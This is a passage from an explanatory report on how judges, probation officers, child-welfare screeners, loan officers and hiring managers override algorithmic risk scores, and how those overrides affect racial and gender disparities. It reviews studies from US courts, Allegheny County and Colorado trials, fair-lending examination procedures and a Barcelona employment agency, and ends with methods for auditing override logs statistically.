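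The findings are consistent with Canadian studies reviewed by Cohen and colleagues, in which overrides weakened prediction for both Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people. In one of those studies, prediction got worse even though most overrides lowered the risk level, so the problem isn't limited to excessive caution. Cohen and colleagues still advise against banning overrides, because officers might then alter the scores instead. The federal system later told officers to wait for a thorough background investigation before assigning a supervision level to someone convicted of a sex offence.

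### Parole in Georgia

Assamidanov and Powell (2023) viewed harsh overrides much more favourably in *Striking a Balance*, a Georgia study that used records of more than 25,000 people released on parole between 2013 and 2015. Powell worked for the state agency that supervises people on parole. The tool scores each person from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialised for 9 and 10. The analysis covers the 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cutoff, at 5, 6, 8 or 9.

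The paper gives conflicting counts of overrides. Its summary of cases lists 1,254 harsh and 941 lenient, but its breakdown by recommended level adds up to 941 harsh and 1,254 lenient. The second version is probably right because it better matches the paper's overall averages. On those numbers, officers made harsh overrides for 11% of the people near a cutoff and lenient ones for 15%.

White people made up 35% of those with harsh overrides and 43% of those for whom officers followed the tool. The data include only Black and white people, so these shares imply that officers made harsh overrides for roughly 13% of Black people and 9% of white people in the sample. Lenient overrides were about equally common in both groups, at 15%.

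Such a difference could arise without any bias. Suppose 430 white and 570 Black people are near a cutoff, and officers raise the supervision level of 30% of people with a violent record and 5% of everyone else, whatever their race. If 15% of the white people and 30% of the Black people have a violent record, officers raise the level of 38 white people and 71 Black people. White people are 35% of those whose level was raised and 44% of the rest, almost the same as in Georgia.

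People with harsh overrides had served an average of 2.5 years in prison, compared with 1.7 for those whose officers followed the tool. They also had more arrests for violence and were more often male. In an analysis of many factors together, violent offences, drug offences, earlier violent convictions and certain parole conditions each made a harsh override more likely. Assamidanov and Powell do not name race among the significant factors.

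This doesn't show that the officers were unbiased either. The score already includes earlier arrests for violence, so officers who reacted to those arrests may have counted them twice, which would affect Black people more if they had more such arrests. Controlling for criminal history also hides any disparity that arises through it. Testing for bias would require override rates by race for people with the same score and the same actual risk, which the paper doesn't provide.

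The results on rearrest can't fill this gap. Within three years, 55% of people with harsh overrides had a new arrest, compared with 62% of those whose officers followed the tool and 63% of those with lenient overrides. After adjustments, harsh overrides were associated with arrest rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower, while lenient overrides showed no significant difference. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that closer supervision reduced reoffending and that officers could relax supervision safely. They argue that the true benefit is probably larger, since officers would have chosen riskier people for harsh overrides.

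Their own figures cast doubt on that argument. People who received harsh overrides were slightly older than those for whom officers followed the tool, and had fewer earlier arrests for felonies, property crime and drugs. These differences suggest they were less likely to be rearrested even without closer supervision. The estimated effect also fell from 8.0 to 6.0 points once the analysis included criminal history, and accounting for unrecorded differences might reduce it further.

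Assamidanov and Powell describe the assignment of officers to parolees as random, but their main analysis compares parolees with and without overrides, and officers chose who received one. The random assignment would have been a strength if they had compared parolees assigned to strict officers with those assigned to lenient ones.

### Where the four settings agree and conflict

Decision-makers kept considerable control in every setting. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia overrode roughly half or more of the lenient recommendations. Officers in Georgia overrode about a quarter of all recommendations near the cutoffs, and federal officers overrode about a tenth of all levels. The rules may explain some of this variation, since a federal officer needed a supervisor's approval and a Kentucky judge only had to give a brief reason. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, reviewing research on courts, find that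 the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing and that judges often override them.

The size of a racial gap in overrides also depended heavily on what the researchers counted. Most of Kentucky's gap came from differences between judges, and most of the federal gap came from a written policy, so training individual reviewers to be less biased would have left most of the disparity in place. These findings do not show that the disparity was harmless.

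Evidence from Kentucky and Virginia conflicts on whether greater compliance would reduce racial disparity. In Kentucky, disparity grew because the judges with the most Black defendants followed the recommendation least. In Virginia, it grew in the courts that responded most, and Stevenson and Doleac's simulations suggest, though not robustly, that full compliance would have increased it statewide.

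The cutoffs may explain the difference. Kentucky's lenient recommendation covered most cases, so higher scores kept relatively few Black defendants from receiving it. Virginia's covered a narrower group, so a higher average score excluded more people. But full compliance in Kentucky would have widened the gap from about 1.4 points before the law to 3.3, while freeing most defendants of both races from money bail.

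In both the federal and Georgia studies, people whom officers moved to a stricter level had fewer new arrests than others at that level. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that officers misjudged the risk, while Assamidanov and Powell take it as a sign that supervision worked. Suppose people with harsh overrides have an arrest rate of 55%, and people with similar scores and no override have a rate of 62%. These rates fit either explanation. The officers may have picked people whose risk was already 55%, in which case the extra supervision achieved nothing. Or they may have picked people with a risk of 62% or more, and the supervision prevented at least 7 arrests per hundred people.

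Black parolees in Georgia received more of the harsh overrides. If the first explanation is right, they had to report more often, faced more restrictions and had more chances to break a parole condition, with no gain in safety. If the second is right, the overrides kept some of them from being arrested again.

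## Overrides in child protection

Studies of child protection can answer some questions that court records leave open. Researchers have randomised which families get a score, transcribed workers' discussions of scores, and examined what workers did when a computer fault showed them the wrong scores.

### From phone call to investigation

Teachers, doctors, police officers and members of the public report suspected abuse or neglect to a hotline. A worker then either screens the report in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screens it out, which means no further action is taken. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the statute defines it, so workers in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decide only on the other reports, most of which allege neglect.

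Workers who screen child welfare reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton, et al., 2022) describes the tool's first version, which used county records to predict whether each child would be reported again within two years if the worker screened the report out, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the worker screened it in. The tool converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the report.

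In Allegheny County, a hotline worker gathered information, recommended a decision, ran the tool and passed the file to a supervisor, who made the final decision. A foster care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, but supervisors could still screen the report out if they documented their reasons, and they did so for 21% of the children with that label. Allegheny County DHS (2024), which runs the hotline, stresses that its screeners always keep their discretion.

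An investigation is the more severe decision for a family, so investigating a referral despite a low score is a harsh override, and screening out a referral with a high score is a lenient one. These terms reflect the family's position, and a harsh override may be kinder to a child in danger.

### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

For more than a year after the tool's launch, some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw miscalculated scores. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used it in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to study whether workers followed these scores. They compared the displayed and correct scores for 27,575 child records from 11,802 reports.

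When the displayed score was wrong, workers often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among children with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30% of the rest. Among children whose correct score warranted the mandatory label, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score was displayed. Workers investigated 66% of all children with the mandatory label, but 57% of those labeled by mistake.

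They paid at least some attention to the tool. After it was introduced, the investigation rate among children whose correct score called for the label rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%.

This is good evidence that workers can protect families from a broken tool, but it doesn't show that they noticed the errors. They could look up the correct family history in the county's database, so a worker who read the file and paid little attention to the score would have produced the same pattern. The fault also can't show whether workers recognise a bad prediction based on correct facts, because the tool's facts were wrong.

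These workers had also learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that, in child abuse hotline screening, less experienced workers' decisions matched the score more closely than those of senior staff who had worked without the tool, which gives some reason to doubt that they would. The study found no evidence that this pattern depended on the child's race.

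Introducing the tool changed racial gaps only slightly. Investigation rates fell a little for Black children and rose a little for white children. Among children whose correct score called for the mandatory label, investigation rates rose for both groups, slightly more for white children.

### The racial gap under the tool and under workers

Cheng and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone, assuming that every child with a score of 15 or more, where the "high risk" label begins, would be investigated. In their original data, this rule produced the 20-point racial gap described earlier, which workers using the tool narrowed to 9 points. After the county supplied corrected records, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

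| Who decides (corrected data) | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The county has never used the tool alone, and the size of the tool's gap depends on the assumed cutoff. A cutoff of 15 gives the second-largest gap of those the researchers tried, but the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cutoff from 10 to 20.

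Cheng and colleagues explain the narrowing by noting that workers screened out 22.3% of all Black children against the tool's advice, compared with 17.6% of all white children. Like any raw override rate, these shares can mislead, and dividing by the number of children with each recommendation gives a different picture. In the original data, workers made lenient overrides for 31% of the Black children the tool would have investigated and 35% of the white children. They made harsh overrides for 45% of the Black children it would have screened out and about 40% of the white children. (The paper prints 29.5% for white children's harsh overrides as a share of all white children, but its own totals imply 19.5%, the figure used here.)

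Workers were therefore slightly harsher towards Black children than towards white children with the same recommendation. The gap still narrowed because they often overrode the tool for both groups. If they had applied the white children's override rates to everyone, the gap would have fallen to about 5 points instead of 9. The difference in override rates may not reflect bias, since Black children tended to have higher scores within each recommendation. Among children the tool recommended investigating, 52% of the Black children and 44% of the white children had the mandatory label.

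The researchers also observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. Most of their explanations concerned information the score left out. Workers complained that the score ignored the current allegation and was too high for families with a long history of contact with public services. In one case, a child whose family had used public mental health services more than 50 times scored 20. The caseworker wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody, which left little for an investigator to do.

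Five caseworkers said they considered race, but only to account for bias in who gets reported. One described a white teenager with severely damaged teeth whose dentist had not reported the family, and attributed this to the boy's race. Other workers said they never looked at race, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". The interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a newer version of the tool, so they are better evidence of how workers think about the score than of why the gap narrowed in 2016–18.

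### Whether a smaller gap costs accuracy

An official ethical analysis of the tool claimed that it was more accurate than any alternative. If so, workers who override it may be narrowing the gap by making more mistakes, either investigating families without cause or leaving children in danger. The original results seemed to support this objection: 51.0% of the tool's decisions were accurate, compared with 46.5% of the workers'. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

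The accuracy measure is also weak. A decision to investigate counted as accurate if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision to screen out counted as accurate if neither happened. But the agency's own decision affects both outcomes. As one caseworker said of foster care, "we're the only ones that can remove the children". Workers also said they were judging immediate safety, such as whether there was food in the house, rather than what might happen over two years.

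That reply is only partly convincing, because a score can be useful to workers even if it predicts something other than what they look for. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which children with higher scores from the tool's second version had more injury-related hospital visits.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, dismiss the tool-only comparison as "purely theoretical" and instead compare workers' decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Using reports from 2010 to 2020, they found that before the tool, Black children were 11 percentage points more likely than white children to be investigated, and that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, mostly among high-risk reports. They also found that mistaken investigations and missed cases, both judged by later removals from home,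 became less common for both Black and white children.

A tool with a large racial gap can still narrow the gap in workers' decisions. Suppose workers would investigate 60% of high-scoring Black children and 50% of high-scoring white children. If a mandatory label raises both rates to 70%, the gap among these children disappears, even though more Black children have the label.

The estimate is valid only if nothing else changed for one race but not the other when the tool was introduced. Trends before 2016 support this assumption. However, two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, and the corrected data in the table show a smaller change, from 7.8 to 7.1 points, over a shorter period.

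### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* reports a trial by Grimon and Mills in a large Colorado county. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022. Earlier drafts of the paper had a different title, so citations of "Grimon and Mills" and of *Better Together?* refer to the same experiment.

Teams of about five workers met each weekday to discuss new reports. The first time a household appeared, a computer randomly assigned it to a group whose scores the team could see or to one whose scores were hidden. The household stayed in that group if someone reported it again. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted the child's removal to foster care within two years and did not use the current allegation. Teams didn't have to use the score, but their notes mention it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

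The overall share of children investigated stayed at about 30%. To measure harm, the researchers used hospital records, which the agency doesn't control. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which was just statistically significant. The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them.

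In the trial, Black children were 20 percentage points more likely than other children to be investigated when teams worked without scores. Access to scores lowered the investigation rate for Black children by about 13 percentage points, but this estimate is imprecise because the sample included only 170 Black children.

No team let the tool decide, so Grimon and Mills inferred the third set of results. They ranked the children whose teams saw no scores by predicted risk and assumed that the tool would select the top 30% for investigation, the same share that the teams investigated. The resulting gaps by race, ethnicity, gender and income were larger than those under teams with scores. The tool would also have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without scores did.

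Counting who would be investigated requires few assumptions, but the rule is unrealistic. State law requires investigating some low-scoring children and prohibits investigating some high-scoring ones. An agency that automated the decision would have to build in these legal requirements, which might change the gaps between groups.

The harm children would suffer under the tool alone is harder to estimate. When the tool and the team agreed, the researchers used the child's actual outcome. When only the team investigated, they assumed the child would have been no worse off without an investigation, which favours the tool. When only the tool would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation. Teams with scores did about as well as this best case for the tool, or slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that teams with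 scores do better than the tool alone is therefore stronger for racial and income gaps than for harm.

The teams investigated at almost the same rate whatever the score, with or without access to the tool. In the earlier formula, 1 − *h* − *l* was close to zero, as it would be if they had tossed coins, so hardly any of the tool's gap could reach the final decisions. But the teams seem to have chosen better when they could see the score. Children they screened out had fewer harm-related hospital visits afterwards, and investigators found injuries more often among the children they visited, up 5 percentage points from 6%. The teams' notes suggest that the score prompted more discussion of siblings, custody and recent changes in the family.

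The trial found that scores reduced differences in harm between groups by 50–80%, but these estimates could be due to chance. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result, which the researchers later traced to an error in how a software command handled their variables.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which randomised access to a risk score in 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see the score, the children at highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care or receive services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. In Colorado, by contrast, teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

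### How workers explain their disagreement

A third trial, in Douglas County, Colorado, recorded workers' meetings. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts covering 207 reports, some of which came with a score. Workers were supposed to look at the score after their first discussion and consider it before making the final decision.

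When the score matched their view, the workers accepted it without question. They found scores in the middle of the scale unhelpful, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". They had to make a yes-or-no decision, so they had no obvious use for an 8 or a 12. The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who later went into foster care, but the workers discussed only the score.

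When the score contradicted them, workers usually looked for a fault in the tool. Their explanations fell into three types:

- **Too much weight on the past.** Workers screened out one report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns. They expected low scores for families with no history, however serious the new allegation.
- **Too much weight on certain facts.** They suspected that any mention of alcohol raised the score, even when the parents had recently stopped drinking.
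- **Missing context.** They knew, for example, that a parent was already seeing a counsellor, or that an accusation came from the other parent during a divorce.

Some of these explanations were sound, because the tool had no information about the current allegation. Others were guesses. For example, workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool didn't use those records. Few workers had learned how the tool worked, and some admitted that they hadn't read the training material. A worker's reason for an override can therefore be sincere but mistaken about the tool.

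The score changed the final decision in only two cases, with scores of 16 and 20, and both times workers moved towards investigating. Across all the reports, scores were not significantly associated with decisions. The sample was small and came from the tool's first months, when workers knew researchers were recording them. Eiermann and colleagues don't compare racial groups, so their analysis can't show whether workers explained away high scores more readily for some families than for others.

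### Why gaps narrow here more often than in courts

Overrides probably affected disparity differently in Allegheny County and Kentucky partly because the tools' own gaps between groups differed in size. The Allegheny County tool had a gap of about 18 points that frequent overrides could shrink, while Kentucky's bail recommendations had a gap of only about 3 points, which left judges more room to add a gap of their own.

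The effect of overrides also depends on how the work is organised. Kentucky's gap came mostly from differences between judges, whereas the child protection studies mostly cover single counties, where one office applies one set of customs and a few supervisors or small teams review the cases. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less between Allegheny workers after the tool was introduced. A study of a whole state might find more variation.

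Child protection workers may also have more useful information that their tools don't use. The Colorado tools excluded the allegation, which often decides whether an investigation is necessary, whereas bail tools usually include the current charge. Federal probation officers often justified overrides with facts their tool had already counted.

The difference may arise because a child protection agency can investigate only so many families. The investigation rate stayed at about 45% in Allegheny and 30% in the Colorado trial, so a worker who is harsher towards one family has less time for another. A judge setting bail has no such quota. Fear of blame probably doesn't explain the difference, because a worker who screens out a report about a child who later dies faces at least as much blame as a judge who releases someone dangerous.

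The contrast with courts may also be weaker than it looks, because it rests on a few counties that gave researchers access. Cheng and colleagues note that agencies are often reluctant to share such information, and an agency that suspected its overrides were widening gaps would have less reason to share it. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) is the broadest study, covering 121 counties in eight states, but it measures the effect of adopting a tool rather than overriding one, and it examines tools used during investigations rather than at the hotline. Confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1% in counties that adopted the tools, mainly among Hispanic and Black children and those at lower risk.

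A smaller racial gap in investigations is not always good for children. If workers screen out more Black children, some who need protection may go without it. In the Colorado trial, the researchers found no increase in harm among the low-scoring Black children whom teams investigated less often, but some of the groups they compared had as few as 23 children, too few to rule one out.

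## Overrides in lending and hiring

Bank examiners in the United States have a written procedure for checking whether loan officers override credit scores more favourably for some groups than for others. They distinguish *low-side overrides*, which approve applicants who score below the bank's cut-off, from *high-side overrides*, which deny applicants who score above it. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Examination Handbook* (2007), which covered savings institutions, already listed the number of each kind among the records examiners should obtain.

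### How examiners compare overrides by group

Several federal agencies describe the comparison in the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published a more detailed version in *Fair Lending* (2023).

Overrides attract attention because they let human judgement back into a mechanical decision. If a bank handles applications alike before scoring and always follows a lawful score, different results for applicants with different scored facts aren't evidence of unequal treatment, because those applicants aren't comparable. Once staff can depart from the score, an examiner can ask why one applicant got an exception and another didn't. The OCC considers unequal treatment more likely among applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, because staff have room to help them or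 to find strengths that make up for a weakness.

Suppose a bank's cut-off is 660, and it approves a white applicant with a score of 630 because the applicant's savings would cover a year of payments. If 630 is the lowest score among the white low-side overrides, examiners check whether any Black applicants the bank denied with scores of 630 or more had similar savings. If the bank denied a Black applicant with a 700 because of a short job history, examiners also look for white applicants with a 700 or less whom it approved despite equally short histories. The bank's managers have to explain any matches.

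The OCC's version adds a statistical check, before anyone opens the files, of whether staff used overrides in similar proportions for both groups and consistently for similar applications. The raw override rate can mislead here too, so it is more useful to compare the two groups on their approval rates below the cut-off and on their denial rates above it.

File comparison depends on recorded reasons, so the OCC treats frequent use of "other" or "miscellaneous" as a warning sign, along with excessive overrides and unranked lists of criteria. It also tells examiners to be sceptical of a "gut feeling" unless the loan officer can point to a specific fact about creditworthiness.

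A bank may answer that one loan officer is stricter than another. Examiners then ask for evidence that each officer was consistently strict or lenient with both groups, and that the two served similar proportions of the protected group. If those proportions differ, a gap can open between groups even when each officer treats them alike, as in the earlier example of the two judges.

Some unequal treatment never appears as an override. A loan officer might advise one applicant to pay off a credit card before the bank calculates the score, and say nothing to another. To look for this, the OCC suggests comparing 50 denied applicants from the protected group who scored just below the cut-off with 50 approved applicants from the comparison group who scored just above it.

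The procedure requires examiners to know each applicant's group. Lenders must record race and gender for mortgage applications, but federal rules generally prohibit them from asking about either for other loans. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, note an exception for lenders testing their own compliance, though few use it. Regulators have sometimes estimated race from surnames and addresses instead. Errors in those estimates can obscure a real difference between groups, and comparisons of individual files are much less certain when examiners know only each applicant's probable race.

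### What remains in force in 2026

OCC examinations still include the override comparison, which tests for disparate treatment. In July 2025, the agency removed disparate impact from its fair-lending booklet and told examiners to stop looking for it. The bulletin announcing the change, *Fair Lending* (2025), states that examinations for disparate treatment continue.

Other agencies have made similar changes. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation removed disparate impact from four chapters of its examination manual in August 2025, according to RegReport's *FDIC removes references to ‘disparate impact’* (2025). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which has primary authority over fair lending at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, dropped disparate impact from its Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules, effective 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig cautions in *CFPB Final Rule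 Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the law. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

These changes leave a gap in the supervision of overrides that follow a written policy. Suppose a bank approves anyone below its cut-off who keeps $50,000 in an account there. Among applicants below the cut-off, 20 of every 100 white applicants and 5 of every 100 Black applicants qualify. Examiners comparing files would see that the bank applied its rule consistently and would find no disparate treatment. Under the older approach, they could also have asked whether the bank needed the rule and whether a less harmful one would serve the same purpose.

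States may fill part of this gap. California legislators passed a bill that would let the state step up enforcement of discrimination law in lending and housing (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

### Mortgage denials and automated underwriting

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, estimated how much of the racial gap in mortgage denials could come from lenders' discretion. They used confidential federal records of applications from 2018 and 2019, which include the applicant's race, credit score and debts relative to income, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and the recommendation of an automated underwriting system.

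An automated underwriting system checks whether a loan meets the standards of the agencies that buy or insure mortgages. It doesn't use race. The lender makes the final decision and may deny an application the system approved, for example because the lender can't verify the applicant's income.

Black and Hispanic applicants had lower credit scores and higher debts on average, and the automated systems approved them less often. Recorded risk factors explained most of the gap in denials, but a gap of about 1 to 2 percentage points remained among applicants with similar records.

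Discretion may not explain all of the remaining 1 to 2 points. The automated systems use details that the federal records lack, such as the applicant's savings and full credit history. Bhutta and colleagues used this to test for hidden differences in risk. If a system that doesn't use race approves minority applicants less often than white applicants with the same recorded facts, the two groups must differ in facts that the researchers can't see. The researchers found such differences and concluded that they explain at least part of the remaining gap.

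The estimate could also miss some discrimination. Federal records don't show whether a loan officer helped one applicant more than another before submitting the file, and such help can change the automated recommendation. They also leave out people whom a lender discouraged from applying. An average across lenders can hide a few that treat groups very differently, which is one reason for examiners to check banks individually.

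Discretion may matter more in other kinds of lending. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) describes a study of people who applied for a car loan and a higher credit card limit in the same year. The study found strong racial discrimination in car loans, where applicants deal with staff, and none in credit card decisions, which are mostly automated. The paper also cites research in which online lenders charged minority borrowers about as much extra as traditional lenders did, so removing personal contact doesn't always close a price gap.

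### A claim about lenders that comes from judges

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that most lender overrides either do no better than random or systematically favour groups that are already advantaged. They cite a study by Angelova and colleagues, which examined bail judges and contains no data on lenders. In that study, most judges' overrides were no better than random, and the 10% of judges who outperformed the algorithm improved both accuracy and fairness.

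The bail study's result may not carry over to lending. Bail judges in that city usually decided in minutes. A lender can ask for documents, loses money when a borrower defaults, and can compare the repayment of every loan it approves with the loan's score. These conditions might make lenders' overrides better than judges', but a loan officer whose pay depends on the number of loans might make worse ones. Neither the bail study nor the mortgage study measures how accurate lenders' overrides are.

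The mistake affects part of Sargeant and colleagues' argument. They consider whether to hide an uncertain prediction from the reviewer or show it with a yellow warning flag. They prefer the flag under British discrimination law, mainly because it keeps the prediction available and doesn't send some groups into a separate process. That reasoning doesn't depend on the claim about lenders. But they also conclude that, by default, nobody should expect lenders who approve applicants against an uncertain prediction to help under-represented groups, and this conclusion relies on the bail study.

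### Managers who overrule a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), the best-known study of overrides in hiring, measures the quality of hires by how long they stay in the job. It examines 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could still choose whom to hire. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer.

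Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant over a higher-rated one in the same pool who was not hired. Suppose a manager has three vacancies, four green applicants and six yellow ones, and hires one green and two yellow applicants. Each of the two yellow hires was chosen over the three remaining green applicants, which makes six exceptions. Hiring three yellow applicants would have produced the maximum of twelve, so the manager's exception rate is 50%.

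Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions because they had useful private information, those hires should have stayed at least as long. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistakes.

"Bias" here includes any preference that leads to worse hires, such as favouring people who share a manager's hobbies. The study doesn't test whether exceptions widened or narrowed gaps by race or gender, and its result is compatible with either. Managers who favoured friends from their own social group would hire people who stayed for less time and might widen a racial gap. If one group had lower test scores and managers deliberately made exceptions to hire from it, tenure could also fall, but the gap would narrow.

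Exceptions in hiring also differ from overrides in lending because vacancies are limited. A bank that approves someone below the cut-off needn't deny anyone else. When a manager hires a yellow applicant for the last vacancy, a green applicant loses it, so the same decision is lenient to one person and harsh to another. An auditor who counts only the exceptions that helped someone will miss the applicants those exceptions displaced.

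### An employment agency in Barcelona

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed candidates through several stages of hiring instead of testing a model alone. The audit covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, between September 2017 and September 2022.

An employer sends the agency a vacancy, and one analyst turns the requirements into search terms for TalentClue, a commercial platform that filters and ranks candidates. The analyst reviews the profiles it returns and sends a shortlist to the employer, who makes the final choice.

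Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who compared only these figures would find no problem. The rates at which men and women reached a shortlist differed by type of job:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
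| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Galdón-Clavell uses a ratio of 0.80, a benchmark from American employment guidelines, to flag possible adverse impact. Spanish and European law have no equivalent number. The ratios for mid-salary and full-time jobs fall below 0.80.

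A gap in shortlisting can disappear by the time of hiring if later decisions favor the group shortlisted less often. If analysts shortlist 9 of every 100 women and 12 of every 100 men, and employers hire a third of the shortlisted women and a quarter of the shortlisted men, then 3 of every 100 in each group get jobs. Women and men may still get different jobs. The agency's process matched women to vacancies whose minimum salaries averaged €1,147 less than those for men, and women's averages were lower in 15 of 20 sectors.

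The step from matching to shortlisting most closely reflects the analysts' own decisions. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of shortlisted candidates, so matched women were less than half as likely as matched men to be shortlisted. In healthcare, women's share rose from 70.7% to about 76%. In most sectors, women's share did not change significantly.

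Even so, the audit can't show how much the analysts, the platform or the candidates' characteristics contributed to these gaps. It had no data on qualifications, skills or experience. Education may explain part of the difference, because analysts shortlisted people with higher qualifications about 40% less often than high school graduates, and most of the highly educated candidates were women. An analyst who avoided overqualified people would therefore shortlist fewer women, even without considering gender.

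It is also impossible to count overrides from the records. TalentClue's ranking method is secret, and the agency kept no record of the search terms, which candidates the platform left out, or why someone was left off a shortlist. The platform lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. Because the analyst chooses the search terms, the platform's list is already partly a human decision, and a final choice that follows it exactly could still reflect the analyst's preferences.

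Some of the audit's figures are uncertain. It reports that 24% of the 497,000 records lack gender, yet it also counts more than 240,000 men and more than 240,000 women, which would leave only about 3% without a gender. The finding of equal hiring is also uncertain, because the agency didn't systematically collect data on what happened after it sent out a shortlist. The sample included only 285 non-binary candidates. About 10 of them were shortlisted, compared with roughly 34 if they had been shortlisted at the men's rate.

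The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates roughly halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, which would have cut the gap to a little over 3 points even if women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same. The gap fell further because women's relative chances improved, but the data can't show whether analysts changed their decisions or different people applied.

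## Testing for bias with the decision log alone

The Barcelona audit could not separate the analysts' choices from the platform's because the agency had stored neither. Many courts and banks keep better records. Suppose an auditor has each person's score, recommendation, final decision, group and recorded facts, but did not control which reviewer got which case. The auditor can compare overrides among people with the same recommendation, the same recorded facts or the same estimated risk. These comparisons can give different results for the same reviewers, so the auditor needs to know what each one assumes.

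### Override rates by group

The simplest comparison is among people with the same recommendation. Total override rates mislead because they depend on how often the tool recommends each action, so the auditor checks harsh and lenient overrides separately:

Pr(*D* = 0 | release recommended, *G* = A) = Pr(*D* = 0 | release recommended, *G* = B)

Pr(*D* = 1 | detention recommended, *G* = A) = Pr(*D* = 1 | detention recommended, *G* = B)

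If the log includes scores, the auditor can repeat the comparison at each score to test whether reviewers treat people with the same score equally in both groups. A gap points to bias only if a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups and reviewers have no other relevant information that differs between the groups.

Suppose the tool recommends release for 1,000 people in each group, and reviewers detain 14% of those in A and 9.5% of those in B. The standard error of the 4.5-point gap is

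√(0.14 × 0.86/1,000 + 0.095 × 0.905/1,000) = 1.4 points

The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 1.7 to 7.3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval would include zero if each group had only 100 people. With 100,000 in each, even a gap of 0.4 points would be statistically significant, though few people would consider it serious.

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) suggest in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* that auditors choose a tolerable gap in advance and test whether the real gap exceeds it. The auditor here can be 95% confident that the gap is at least 2.1 points. If the tolerance is 3 points, that is evidence of a gap but not of a violation. They distinguish formal certification, where a false accusation is the more serious error, from early screening, where missing a real violation is worse. Their screening tests accept more false alarms near the tolerance,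 so an internal reviewer might investigate the 4.5-point gap while a regulator would wait for more cases. The tolerance can't be determined statistically, because it depends on the law and on how much harm an override does.

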